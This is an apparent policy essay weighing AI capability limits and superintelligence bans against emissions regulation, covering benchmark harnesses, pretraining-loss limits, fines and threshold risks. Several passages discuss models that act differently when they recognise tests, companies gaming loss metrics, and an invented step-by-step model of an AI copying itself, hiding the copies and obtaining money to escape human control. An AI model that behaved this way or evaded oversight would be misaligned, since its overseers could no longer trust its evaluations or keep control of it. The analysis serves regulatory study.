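An earlier version of the model shows how much this matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, at a cost of $18,817. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that even with reasoning effort set to none, the model scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard one.

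Many news reports, including from Constantin's own outlet, then compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the older score came from the standard harness. There was also no agreement about what the result meant. According to Constantin, OpenAI announced that artificial general intelligence had arrived, based on the 99.9%, but the organisation that had measured the score made no such claim.

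A regulator could end the dispute about scores by naming one harness as the reference method, much as EPA named Method 6C. For sulphur dioxide, the choice of method makes little difference because competent methods give similar results. Here, the choice of harness would have changed the score by 37 points. The standard harness is the same for all developers, but capability means what a system can do when competently equipped, so the higher score is the relevant one for a ban. Someone may also write a better harness next year, so each result is only a lower bound on what a system can do. An official who wants to certify that a system is legal needs an upper bound.

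A system's capability can therefore rise after its training has ended. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described how GPT-5.6 Sol improved, with no change to the model itself, when the company let it retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. Under a capability limit, one certificate at the end of training would not be enough, because a system that was legal when tested could become illegal months later if somebody wrote better software around it.

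### Pretraining loss as a continuous reading

Benchmarks produce a result only when someone runs them. Pretraining loss is much closer to a smokestack monitor, because developers can calculate it throughout the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

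Suppose a model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.5, and the one after that 0.25. The loss over the two tokens is (0.693 + 1.386) ÷ 2, or about 1.04, and better predictions would lower it. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity, which here is e^1.04, or about 2.8. This is about the same uncertainty as in a choice among 2.8 equally likely options.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies use this number for safety. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most modern AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so progress in prediction should indicate a good deal about progress in AI generally. As Kaplan (2026) summarises the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss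 and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

This proposal looks more like an emissions limit than any other proposal for restraining AI. It has a number and a formula, and a company could track the reading during training. Pachocki also published OpenAI's results, which help competitors see where the company stands. Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that these results cover 13 models, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's codebase that the company had held back from training. In a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

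However, the companies do not yet measure loss in a common unit. Loss depends on the test text and on how a developer splits it into tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own data, so an observer can compare the shapes of their curves but not their heights. A regulator could solve much of this problem by measuring loss per character on its own collection of text. It would have to keep the collection secret, because a model that had trained on the text would predict it too easily.

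Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised three deeper objections on 4 December 2026. The first is that pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues with different units.

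| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would miss improvements that don't lower a model's loss, as a monitor in one of a plant's two smokestacks would miss emissions from the other. If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

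Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check Anthropic's internal scores. But the public estimates by Ho and colleagues put the four OpenAI models in the same order, with GPT-4o lowest, then GPT-4.5, o1 and o3. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data similarly. He sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. He adds that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the older results.

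Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by a Chinese news site, explains that a developer could adjust its training to make the loss worse without making the model less capable. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by making its cars look cleaner than they were, whereas an AI company would need to make its model look worse at predicting text, which Kaplan thinks would cost almost nothing.

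His third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce systems that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Both problems also occur in ordinary regulation. In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese uses "teaching to the test" to describe firms meeting the letter of a standard in whatever way suits them best. A loss limit that drove companies towards riskier training would backfire much as the first child-resistant medicine containers did.

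These objections are strong against a limit on loss alone but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which would combine loss with other measurements. Kaplan also supports sharing loss data, and would add a capability score taken after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score would cover reinforcement learning, but it would bring back the problems of saturated benchmarks and competing harnesses.

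Even if regulators could measure loss perfectly, they would be unsure where to set the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

### When a model can recognise a test

If a working instrument gives a low sulphur dioxide reading, the gas contains little sulphur dioxide. Evaluators cannot interpret an AI system's test results so simply, because models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra indicates this in passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

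If a model solves a hard problem in a test, it has the ability to solve it, whether or not it recognised that it was being tested. A failure, or a record of good behaviour, is weaker evidence, because the model might act differently outside the test. A ban depends heavily on this weaker evidence, since a developer would have to show what its system cannot do.

### Volkswagen and the road test

Supporters of a ban can reply that pollution measurement has serious faults too, and that emissions law has survived them. In the best-known case, Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on only during it. American rules limited the cars' nitrogen oxides to 0.07 grams per mile, but EPA found that emissions in normal driving could reach 40 times that limit. Volkswagen sold close to half a million of these cars in the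 United States, from the 2009 to the 2015 model years, and about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

Engineers at West Virginia University were not looking for fraud when they found the problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had asked them to measure how diesel cars performed on American roads. They put portable analysers in three cars and drove them through cities, along motorways and up hills. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly complied.

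The university published the results in May 2014. California regulators and the EPA pressed Volkswagen for an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in U.S. criminal and civil penalties.

The Volkswagen case answers part of the objection about measurement. Regulation can still work when a product reacts to the test, provided that somebody can check the product in another way. The road test worked because the engineers could get a Jetta without Volkswagen's permission, ordinary driving showed how the car normally behaved, and their portable analyser measured the same gas in the same units as the laboratory.

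For AI, one equivalent would be to look at what systems accomplish outside tests. According to METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security to see whether language models had sped up the rate of discovery. A company could not easily fake such a record, and the results do not depend on a benchmark. But discoveries take time to appear in public, and many things besides AI affect their number, so the method is more like sampling a city's air than testing one car.

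The other equivalent is to send independent people into the laboratories. Faisal reports that Kaplan has proposed having outside auditors work inside AI companies and check measurements on models the public cannot use. METR's study of Anthropic's research already comes fairly close to this, although the public version has redactions. Such auditors could see a system before its release, but unlike the engineers in West Virginia, they need the company to let them in. A ban would have to give them a legal right of entry and access to the same tools the company's staff use with the model.

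### Judging smoke by eye

Supporters of a ban can also point out that emissions law does not always require an instrument. Under EPA's Method 9, trained observers judge by eye the opacity of smoke, which is the share of background light it blocks. The observer stands with the sun behind them and records an estimate every 15 seconds, to the nearest 5%. An agency can use the average of 24 estimates, taken over six minutes, to prove that a source exceeded its limit.

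EPA requires observers to pass a test. Each candidate judges 25 plumes of black smoke and 25 of white smoke from a machine that measures the true opacity with a light meter. No single estimate may be wrong by more than 15 percentage points, and the average error for each colour may not exceed 7.5 points. Observers must pass again every six months. In 1973 a federal appeals court questioned the reliability of opacity readings in a case about cement plants. EPA responded with field trials of its observers and issued a revised method the following year.

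A similar procedure could work for AI up to a point. Regulators could ask panels of specialists to compare a system's work with that of leading human experts, without telling them which was which. They could first test the panels on problems with known answers and exclude members whose judgements were unreliable. The law would then not need a single index of capability, and it could cover skills that lack good benchmarks.

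EPA can certify a smoke observer because it has a machine that can produce smoke of any opacity, and it can measure that opacity independently. Regulators can find examples of good and bad human work for a panel to practise on, but they have no examples of superintelligent work and no independent way to check the panel's opinion of it. Certified panels could reasonably support a legal limit at or below the level of human experts, but nobody could tell whether a panel was right at the level MIRI's definition describes.

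## What if the harm comes at a threshold instead of rising with the dose?

Even if regulators could measure an AI system's capability as reliably as the sulphur dioxide in a smokestack, they would still have to choose a limit. With emissions, setting the limit slightly too high usually does only a little more harm. Proponents of superintelligence bans fear that AI capability could instead rise for years without a catastrophe, until one more step produced a system that people could not control.

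### From particles to dollars

Some of the sulphur dioxide from a coal plant turns into fine particles in the air. These are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs. Researchers estimate the harm with cohort studies, which follow large groups of people for years and compare death rates in places with cleaner and dirtier air.

In the Harvard Six Cities study (1993), Douglas Dockery and colleagues followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin. Johanna Lepeule and colleagues extended the study and reported in 2012 that the relation between particle pollution and deaths was linear down to 8 micrograms per cubic metre, well below the American standard of the time. In 2017 Qian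 Di and colleagues found that, among some 60 million older Americans on Medicare, the extra risk per microgram was if anything higher in cleaner areas, and they, like the earlier teams, found no safe level.

For many years EPA relied on two estimates of the slope. One came from Lepeule's team, who found about 14% more deaths for every 10 extra micrograms. The other came from Daniel Krewski and colleagues, who in 2009 put the figure at about 6% for roughly half a million people recruited by the American Cancer Society. The usual formula is:

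relative risk = e^(β × extra micrograms), where β = ln(1.06) ÷ 10, or about 0.0058

For small changes this is almost a straight line. In a city with 10,000 adult deaths a year, one extra microgram all year would mean about 58 more deaths, and a tenth of a microgram about 6.

EPA turned this relation into a value per ton. It used a computer model of weather and chemistry to estimate how much a given industry's emissions add to the particles people breathe. It then used the slope to estimate the resulting deaths, multiplied them by the amount people will pay to avoid small risks of dying (about $7.4 million per death avoided, in 2006 dollars), and divided by the tons emitted. For sulphur dioxide from power plants, the result was tens of thousands of dollars a ton.

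If each ton over the limit does $10,000 of damage (an invented figure), an operator who exceeds it by 10 tons does $100,000 of damage, and one who exceeds it by 20 tons does $200,000. Nobody can name the people who will fall ill, but a court or an agency can estimate the damage and set a fine to match.

EPA has stopped putting a dollar value on these benefits. It announced the change on 12 January 2026 in its analysis of a rule for combustion turbines, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The agency argued that its earlier figures for fine particles and ozone gave the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that emissions are much lower. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) said EPA still considers the health effects. The agency has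 promised to resume the calculations once its models meet "rigorous" standards.

In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, economists at Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, dispute this reasoning. They point out that the methods had passed peer review and that the agency had used them for decades. They also object that the new analysis weighs only the costs to industry.

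EPA is right that a single dollar figure can hide a lot of uncertainty, since its two preferred slopes differ by more than a factor of two. But if the true cost is $5,000 or $20,000 a ton instead of $10,000, 10 excess tons cost $50,000 or $200,000. The harm from a small exceedance is still small, and EPA has not argued that it jumps at some unknown threshold.

### Why steep damage favours a firm cap

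The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) when a regulator should tax pollution and when it should cap it. A tax fixes the cost of the last ton cut but leaves the amount of remaining pollution uncertain, while a cap does the reverse. The choice matters only because regulators cannot predict costs exactly.

In another invented case, each further ton a plant cuts costs $1 more than the one before. The regulator picks a tax and a cap that would both be ideal if its cost forecast were right, but every ton turns out to cost $10 more to cut than forecast. The operator cuts 10 tons fewer than planned under the tax, while under the cap it cuts the planned amount at a higher cost. The table compares each outcome with the best possible response to the higher costs.

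| Damage from one more ton | Best response | Loss under the tax | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | Cut 10 tons fewer | $0 | $50 |
| Rises by $4 with each ton | Cut 2 tons fewer | $160 | $10 |

Weitzman's general formula for the tax's advantage over the cap is σ²(C − D) ÷ 2C². Here C is how fast the cost of cutting another ton rises, D is how fast the damage from another ton rises, and σ² is the variance of the cost surprise, which is 100 for a surprise of $10 either way. The formula gives $50 in favour of the tax in the first row and $150 in favour of the cap in the second.

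Fine particles resemble the first row, so a tax would do at least as well as a limit. A catastrophic threshold is an extreme version of the second row, because one more unit may do no damage or may destroy everything. Weitzman's reasoning therefore supports the drafters' decision to prohibit superintelligence instead of, say, taxing very capable models and letting companies decide whether to pay, but it doesn't establish where the cap should be.

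### A threshold in an unknown place

Suppose a catastrophe will happen at some point between 100 and 200 on a capability scale, with every point equally likely. These numbers are invented, and nobody has such a scale. A developer who reaches 120 runs a 20% risk.

The expected harm still rises in a straight line. Each point of capability above 100 adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, each point adds $1 trillion to the expected cost. An economist could treat a point of capability like a ton of sulphur dioxide, only with a much higher cost.

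The average is a poor guide to what anyone would see, though. Ten excess tons do about as much harm as estimated, but ten excess points, from 100 to 110, do no harm nine times out of ten. After most violations, the developer could truthfully report that nothing had gone wrong, and the official who had insisted on the limit would look overcautious.

Each step that a developer survives makes the next step of the same size riskier. A developer who has survived 120 knows that the threshold lies somewhere in the remaining 80 points, so going on to 130 carries a risk of 10 in 80, or 12.5%, compared with 10% for the first ten points. For a developer who has survived 190, going on to 200 would make disaster certain.

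A different assumption could reverse this. If the threshold had been most likely to lie just above 100, getting past 120 without harm would make 130 look safer. But a developer would need some reason to make that assumption, and success so far doesn't provide one, because it is consistent with either.

### How far below the limit a developer would have to stop

Regulators might decide to allow capability up to 120 and accept the 20% risk. Developers would then have to leave a margin below 120, because measurements have error and each new model is better than the last. If the standard error is 5 points, a model has to score about 110 or less for its developer to be 97.5% sure that its true capability is below 120 (110 + 1.96 × 5 = 119.8).

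| What the safety margin covers | Highest reading that keeps the developer below 120 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 |
| Measurement error | About 110 |
| Measurement error, and a next model that gains exactly 15 points | About 95 |
| Measurement error, and a gain of 15 points with its own standard error of 5 | About 91 |

The last model from which a developer could safely take another step would therefore score about 95, or 91 if the developer could not predict the step exactly. A government that wanted to avoid the dangerous range altogether would have to keep capability below 100, which lowers those starting points to about 75 and 71. Critics would be right that a law against superintelligence was stopping systems far short of it, but that is the purpose of the margin. The coal plant in the earlier example needed no similar margin and averaged 0.194 against a limit of 0.20.

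Scher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in MIRI's draft treaty. They say nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities and that a limit set too high could be disastrous, so they propose capping training below the amount that went into several models already in use.

The margin also shows why checking a limit only after training comes too late. A developer whose model scores 108 complies. If the next model gains 15 points and scores 123, the test will correctly detect a violation, but only after the system exists. A smokestack monitor also detects a violation only after the gas has left the stack, but regulators accept this because a few more tons make little difference.

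A test between training and release may come too late to prevent loss of control, because testers can find out what a system can do only by running it with the tools that bring out its full ability. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them. Developers could reply that a model sitting in a data centre harms nobody, so testing before release is soon enough. This is a fair point about many other dangers, such as members of the public misusing a model.

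A better answer is to take smaller steps. Developers can pause a training run to test the partly trained model, and they can track pretraining loss throughout. Each step is then the gain between two checks, plus whatever later training and better software add. A regulator would still have to know roughly how large that gain could be.

### How large is a step?

The best public evidence on this comes from the loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to them, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast.

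A regulator who had based a margin on three years of steady progress would have been badly wrong within months. If the 15-point steps in the invented example grew by the same factor, a single step from 95 would cross the entire dangerous range.

Loss is not a capability scale, however. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note of 5 December on why OpenAI's loss figures break from their trend while the Epoch Capabilities Index and a second index, the MCI, do not. METR hypothesises that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

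The break may also be less significant than it seems. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI acknowledges its test text is small, though Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation. gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, the company was catching up, and the steep line will not continue.

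That would matter a great deal for forecasting when superintelligence might arrive, but less for setting a safety margin, which has to cover the largest step a developer might take, including a one-off. A regulator would fail to predict a jump such as two years of delayed improvements arriving together.

### Cooperation when nobody knows the threshold

A threshold also affects whether rivals can agree to stop. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett argued that fear of a climate catastrophe can make a treaty self-enforcing. If every country knows that one more defection will bring disaster on all of them, each has a selfish reason to keep its promise. In experiments reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that this works only when people know where the threshold is. Groups still cooperated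 when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold lay.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty about a threshold is too much for a group to cooperate. In their experiment, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could contribute to the group by buying up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each member €0.05, which represented the gradual benefits of cutting emissions. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15.

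Players first made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of what they would give, and then contributed. When the threshold was known to be 150, a group was safe if everyone gave all ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. In the other versions, players knew only a range, and a computerised wheel picked the threshold at the end.

The theory predicts that behaviour changes sharply at a particular width of the range. An extra expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95, after the €0.05 it pays back. If the range is 10 chips wide, that chip lowers the risk of a €15 loss by a tenth, which is worth €1.50, so a selfish player whose partners are doing their share should buy it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75, so the same player should keep the money. The chip's value equals its cost when the range is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide.

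| Threshold | Worth of an extra chip to its buyer | Result for ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Depends on whether the group is short | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | Four were certain to avoid it; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None avoided it | 46% |
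| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | One group had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

Cooperation broke down almost exactly where the theory predicted. Each player in the bottom row would have gone home with €30 if all ten had given every chip, compared with €16 if nobody had given anything. So the players shared an interest in safety, but none had an individual incentive to give.

Knowing that a threshold existed still helped a little, even when players didn't know where it was. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, compared three versions of the game, with 100 students in each. Groups gave 49 chips on average when there was no threshold, 77 when it lay somewhere between 100 and 200, and 151 when they knew it was 150. The uncertain threshold raised contributions by more than half, but they fell far short of the amount needed to avoid catastrophe.

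Real negotiators meet more than once and learn from each round. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) therefore ran a longer game in Australia, with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could give up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group gave less than the threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 avoided catastrophe 90% of the time. Groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance of avoiding it.

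Two more sets of groups began with the wide range and received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed it. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 did not help, and those groups had a 38% chance of staying safe. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance to 61%, although with only ten groups the improvement was not statistically significant. Contributing $22 each would have made these last groups completely safe. Most aimed for about $2 less, the middle of the range, and only two of the ten groups reached the safe amount.

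The players in these experiments were mostly young people at universities playing for small sums, and none had a rival who could win by defecting. AI companies do have such rivals, which probably makes restraint harder for them. There are also fewer AI companies than countries in a climate treaty, which may make restraint easier. But the companies' uncertainty about the threshold is much wider than the roughly 10% at which cooperation survived in the laboratory, and some companies doubt that there is a threshold.

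The experiments are therefore evidence against plans like Pachocki's, which rely on companies adopting limits individually, and for a binding ban. Barrett and Dannenberg draw the same lesson for the climate. Where fear of the threshold is too weak a deterrent, they want treaties that carry their own penalties, such as the trade restrictions that protected the ozone layer.

### Gradual or abrupt?

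The threshold argument would lose much of its force if AI changed the world slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but they expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the basis for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. Hospitals and power grids adopt new tools slowly because mistakes there can do serious harm. If this view is right, AI's harms will come in many small doses and people can adjust the rules after each one, which is how emissions law has always worked.

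Scher and colleagues expect that AI could soon do AI research itself. They think the resulting loop, in which better systems speed up work on their successors, might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Slow adoption by hospitals would not delay this, because AI companies would be using their own systems.

Whether the loop runs away depends on how long each improvement takes compared with the one before. Suppose the first big improvement takes 12 months. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten improvements take about 24 months, and so do a hundred. If each takes 90% as long, ten take about six and a half years. If the problems get harder faster than the researchers get better, so that each improvement takes 10% longer, ten take about 16 years. All three cases are possible when AI does most of the research.

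The most direct evidence is the doubled rate of progress at Anthropic that Schlangen cited, which comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns to prevent further acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

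Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival interpretation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, which is that Anthropic's models may have had the same single boost that OpenAI's had a year earlier. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly dates the wider acceleration to reasoning models, but finds no acceleration on one of its four measures.

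One doubling has happened, but that is not enough to tell whether the next improvement will come sooner still. An abrupt jump through automated research remains plausible but unproven. Kaplan takes the possibility seriously enough to write that developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

Even if capability rises gradually, control could fail abruptly. Suppose a system has to complete 20 steps to escape human control, such as copying itself to outside computers, hiding the copies and obtaining money, and people stop it if it fails at any one of them. A system that succeeds at each step 80% of the time has about a 1% chance of completing all 20. At 90% the chance is 12%, at 95% it is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Raising the success rate at each step from 80% to 99%, an improvement of less than a quarter, therefore makes escape about seventy times as likely.

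The numbers are invented and real steps would not be independent, but the pattern is common wherever success requires many things to go right. It also shows how both sides can be partly correct. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to invest in resilience, which in this example means adding steps. With 40 steps, a system that succeeds at each one 95% of the time has a 13% chance of escaping instead of 36%. A system that succeeds 99% of the time still has a 67% chance. Resilience raises the range of capability at which systems become dangerous, which gives people more time, but capability that keeps rising will eventually reach that range.

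Gradual progress would also help because almost every escape attempt fails at the lower skill levels, so people would probably see several clumsy failures before one succeeded. Regulators could treat these failures as the warning signs that officials at the 2002 workshop on performance standards had asked for. But regulators could not rely on them entirely, because a system good enough to judge its own chances might not try until it was likely to succeed.

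So if progress is gradual, the objection to the emissions model is weaker but still holds. Developers would get more warning and could take smaller steps, and setting a limit on capability would involve less guesswork. But regulators would still need to find the range of capability in which control fails, using only evidence from systems below that range.

### Pollution has thresholds too

Some environmental harms also come at a threshold, most clearly in lakes. Water running off most soils carries minerals that neutralise acid. While there are enough of these minerals, acid rain barely changes a lake's acidity. Once there are too few, the water turns acidic quickly, toxic aluminium washes in from the soil, and fish die. A lake on granite can turn acidic under the same rain that barely affects a lake on limestone, because limestone supplies more of these minerals.

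Scientists call the amount of pollution that an ecosystem can take without significant harm its critical load. A simple formula for lakes is:

critical load = runoff × (natural supply of neutralising minerals − reserve the fish need)

Chemists measure the minerals' capacity to neutralise acid in microequivalents per litre. Norwegian researchers compared water and fish in about a thousand lakes and chose a reserve of 20 for brown trout, which gave roughly a 95% chance of a healthy population. A sensitive lake with a natural supply of 50 and a metre of runoff a year can therefore absorb about 4.8 kilograms of sulphur per hectare each year and still keep that reserve.

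European governments wrote this into law in the 1994 Oslo Protocol, which set different sulphur limits for each country with the aim of closing at least 60% of the gap between acid deposition and the mapped critical loads. They regulated emissions with ordinary numerical limits even though the harm they wanted to prevent came at a threshold.

They could do this because acid rain had already wiped out thousands of fish populations in southern Norway alone. Biologists could compare lakes that still had trout with lakes that had lost them, and use the comparison to set limits for the rest. No similar set of cases exists for superintelligence. If the bans' drafters are right, the first system to cross the threshold would be the only case to study, and by then it would be too late to set the limit.

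## Can a violation be put right after the fact?

After Volkswagen admitted cheating on its diesel tests, American authorities stopped the extra pollution by making the company buy back or repair the cars. They offset past pollution by making Volkswagen pay about $2.9 billion into a fund for cleaner trucks, buses and boats. They also imposed $4.3 billion in penalties, partly to deter other carmakers.

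The authorities could accept an incomplete remedy. For the larger group of cars, the settlement required Volkswagen to buy back or repair at least 85% by mid-2019, and to pay more into the fund if it fell short. The remaining cars kept polluting, but the harm was limited and money could offset it elsewhere.

After a violation, a power plant's operator repairs the scrubber, gives up some of next year's allowances and pays the Acid Rain Program's penalty. People can even undo some of the damage. Norway spreads crushed limestone in acidified lakes and rivers so that fish can live there again.

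If the violation is the existence of a superintelligent system, people can stop it only if they still control the system. They can repair the harm only if it is reversible or somebody can compensate for it. To punish the developer, they need a working court and a defendant with something to lose.

### How large a fine has to be

Economists have a simple rule for fines, which goes back to Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that might escape detection will compare what it gains from a violation with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. To make the company take the whole harm into account, the fine should be:

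fine = harm ÷ chance of detection

If a company's violation does $100 million of harm and has a 25% chance of being detected, the fine should be $400 million. A fine of only $100 million would cost the company $25 million on average, so a violation that saved it $30 million would still be profitable. Smokestack monitors detect almost every excess ton, so penalties for emissions can stay close to the harm.

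The rule fails when the company cannot pay the fine. A company worth $150 million can lose no more than that, however large the fine. With a 25% chance of detection, its expected loss is at most $37.5 million, so it has a financial reason to break the law whenever compliance costs more than that.

Superintelligence makes this problem far worse. If a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people and a court valued each life at only $1 million, the damages would be $8,000 trillion, 8,000 times the value of a $1 trillion company. At the $7.4 million the EPA used for each death avoided, they would be nearly 60,000 times its value.

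At the lower figure, a project with a 1% risk of such a catastrophe has an expected harm of $80 trillion. The company's shareholders would face an expected loss of at most $10 billion, even if the courts survived and every claim succeeded. A project with a projected profit of $50 billion would still look like a good investment to them. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) calls this an extreme case of the "judgment-proof" problem, in which defendants are too poor to pay what they owe.

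In practice, of course, no court would be left to hear the case. The fine rule needs another term for this, the chance that the authorities can still collect:

fine = harm ÷ (chance of detection × chance of collection)

Deterring $100 million of harm requires a $4 billion fine if the chance of detection is 25% and the chance of collection is 10%. As the chance of collection approaches zero, the required fine grows without limit, and at zero no fine deters anyone.

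A catastrophe would kill a developer's executives too, which gives them a reason to be careful even without the threat of a fine. But this incentive works only on people who believe in the danger, and it is weaker for an executive who expects a less careful rival to build the same system next year.

Prison is a better threat than a fine because its deterrent effect doesn't depend on a company's wealth. The American bill's maximum is 20 years, and ControlAI's British draft allows a life sentence. However, executives who expected superintelligence to put them beyond the reach of any court would have little reason to fear a sentence for building it. They would have much more reason to fear arrest during development, while the courts could still punish them, and the British draft's development offence allows such an arrest.

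### When regulators should act first

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell named four factors for deciding when society should let victims sue after an accident and when it should impose safety rules beforehand. They apply to emissions and superintelligence as follows.

| Shavell's factor | Coal plant | Developer of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
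| Who knows more about the risk | The operator knows the plant, but EPA knows the health research | The developer knows its systems best, but nobody knows where the danger begins |
| Whether the company could pay for the harm | Usually, for a small exceedance | Not for a catastrophe |
| Whether the company might escape a lawsuit | Often, since nobody can tell whose particles made them ill | Yes, if the victims are dead or the courts have stopped working |
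| Cost of running the system | Monitoring costs money even when nothing goes wrong | Inspections would also cost money every year, but few companies train frontier models |

Lawsuits work better when companies know much more about the risk than officials do, and they are often cheaper because they cost nothing until harm occurs. Prior regulation works better when companies cannot pay for the harm they cause or are unlikely to be sued. Shavell concluded that societies generally need both.

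By this reasoning, emissions limits are already a form of prior regulation, because EPA can penalise the release of the gas before anybody falls ill. With superintelligence, officials would have to act even earlier, before anyone has built it. The American bill does some of this. Stan reports that after the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the new department.

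### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave another reason to act early in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They showed that an irreversible act has an extra disadvantage when people expect to learn more later, because it prevents them from using what they learn.

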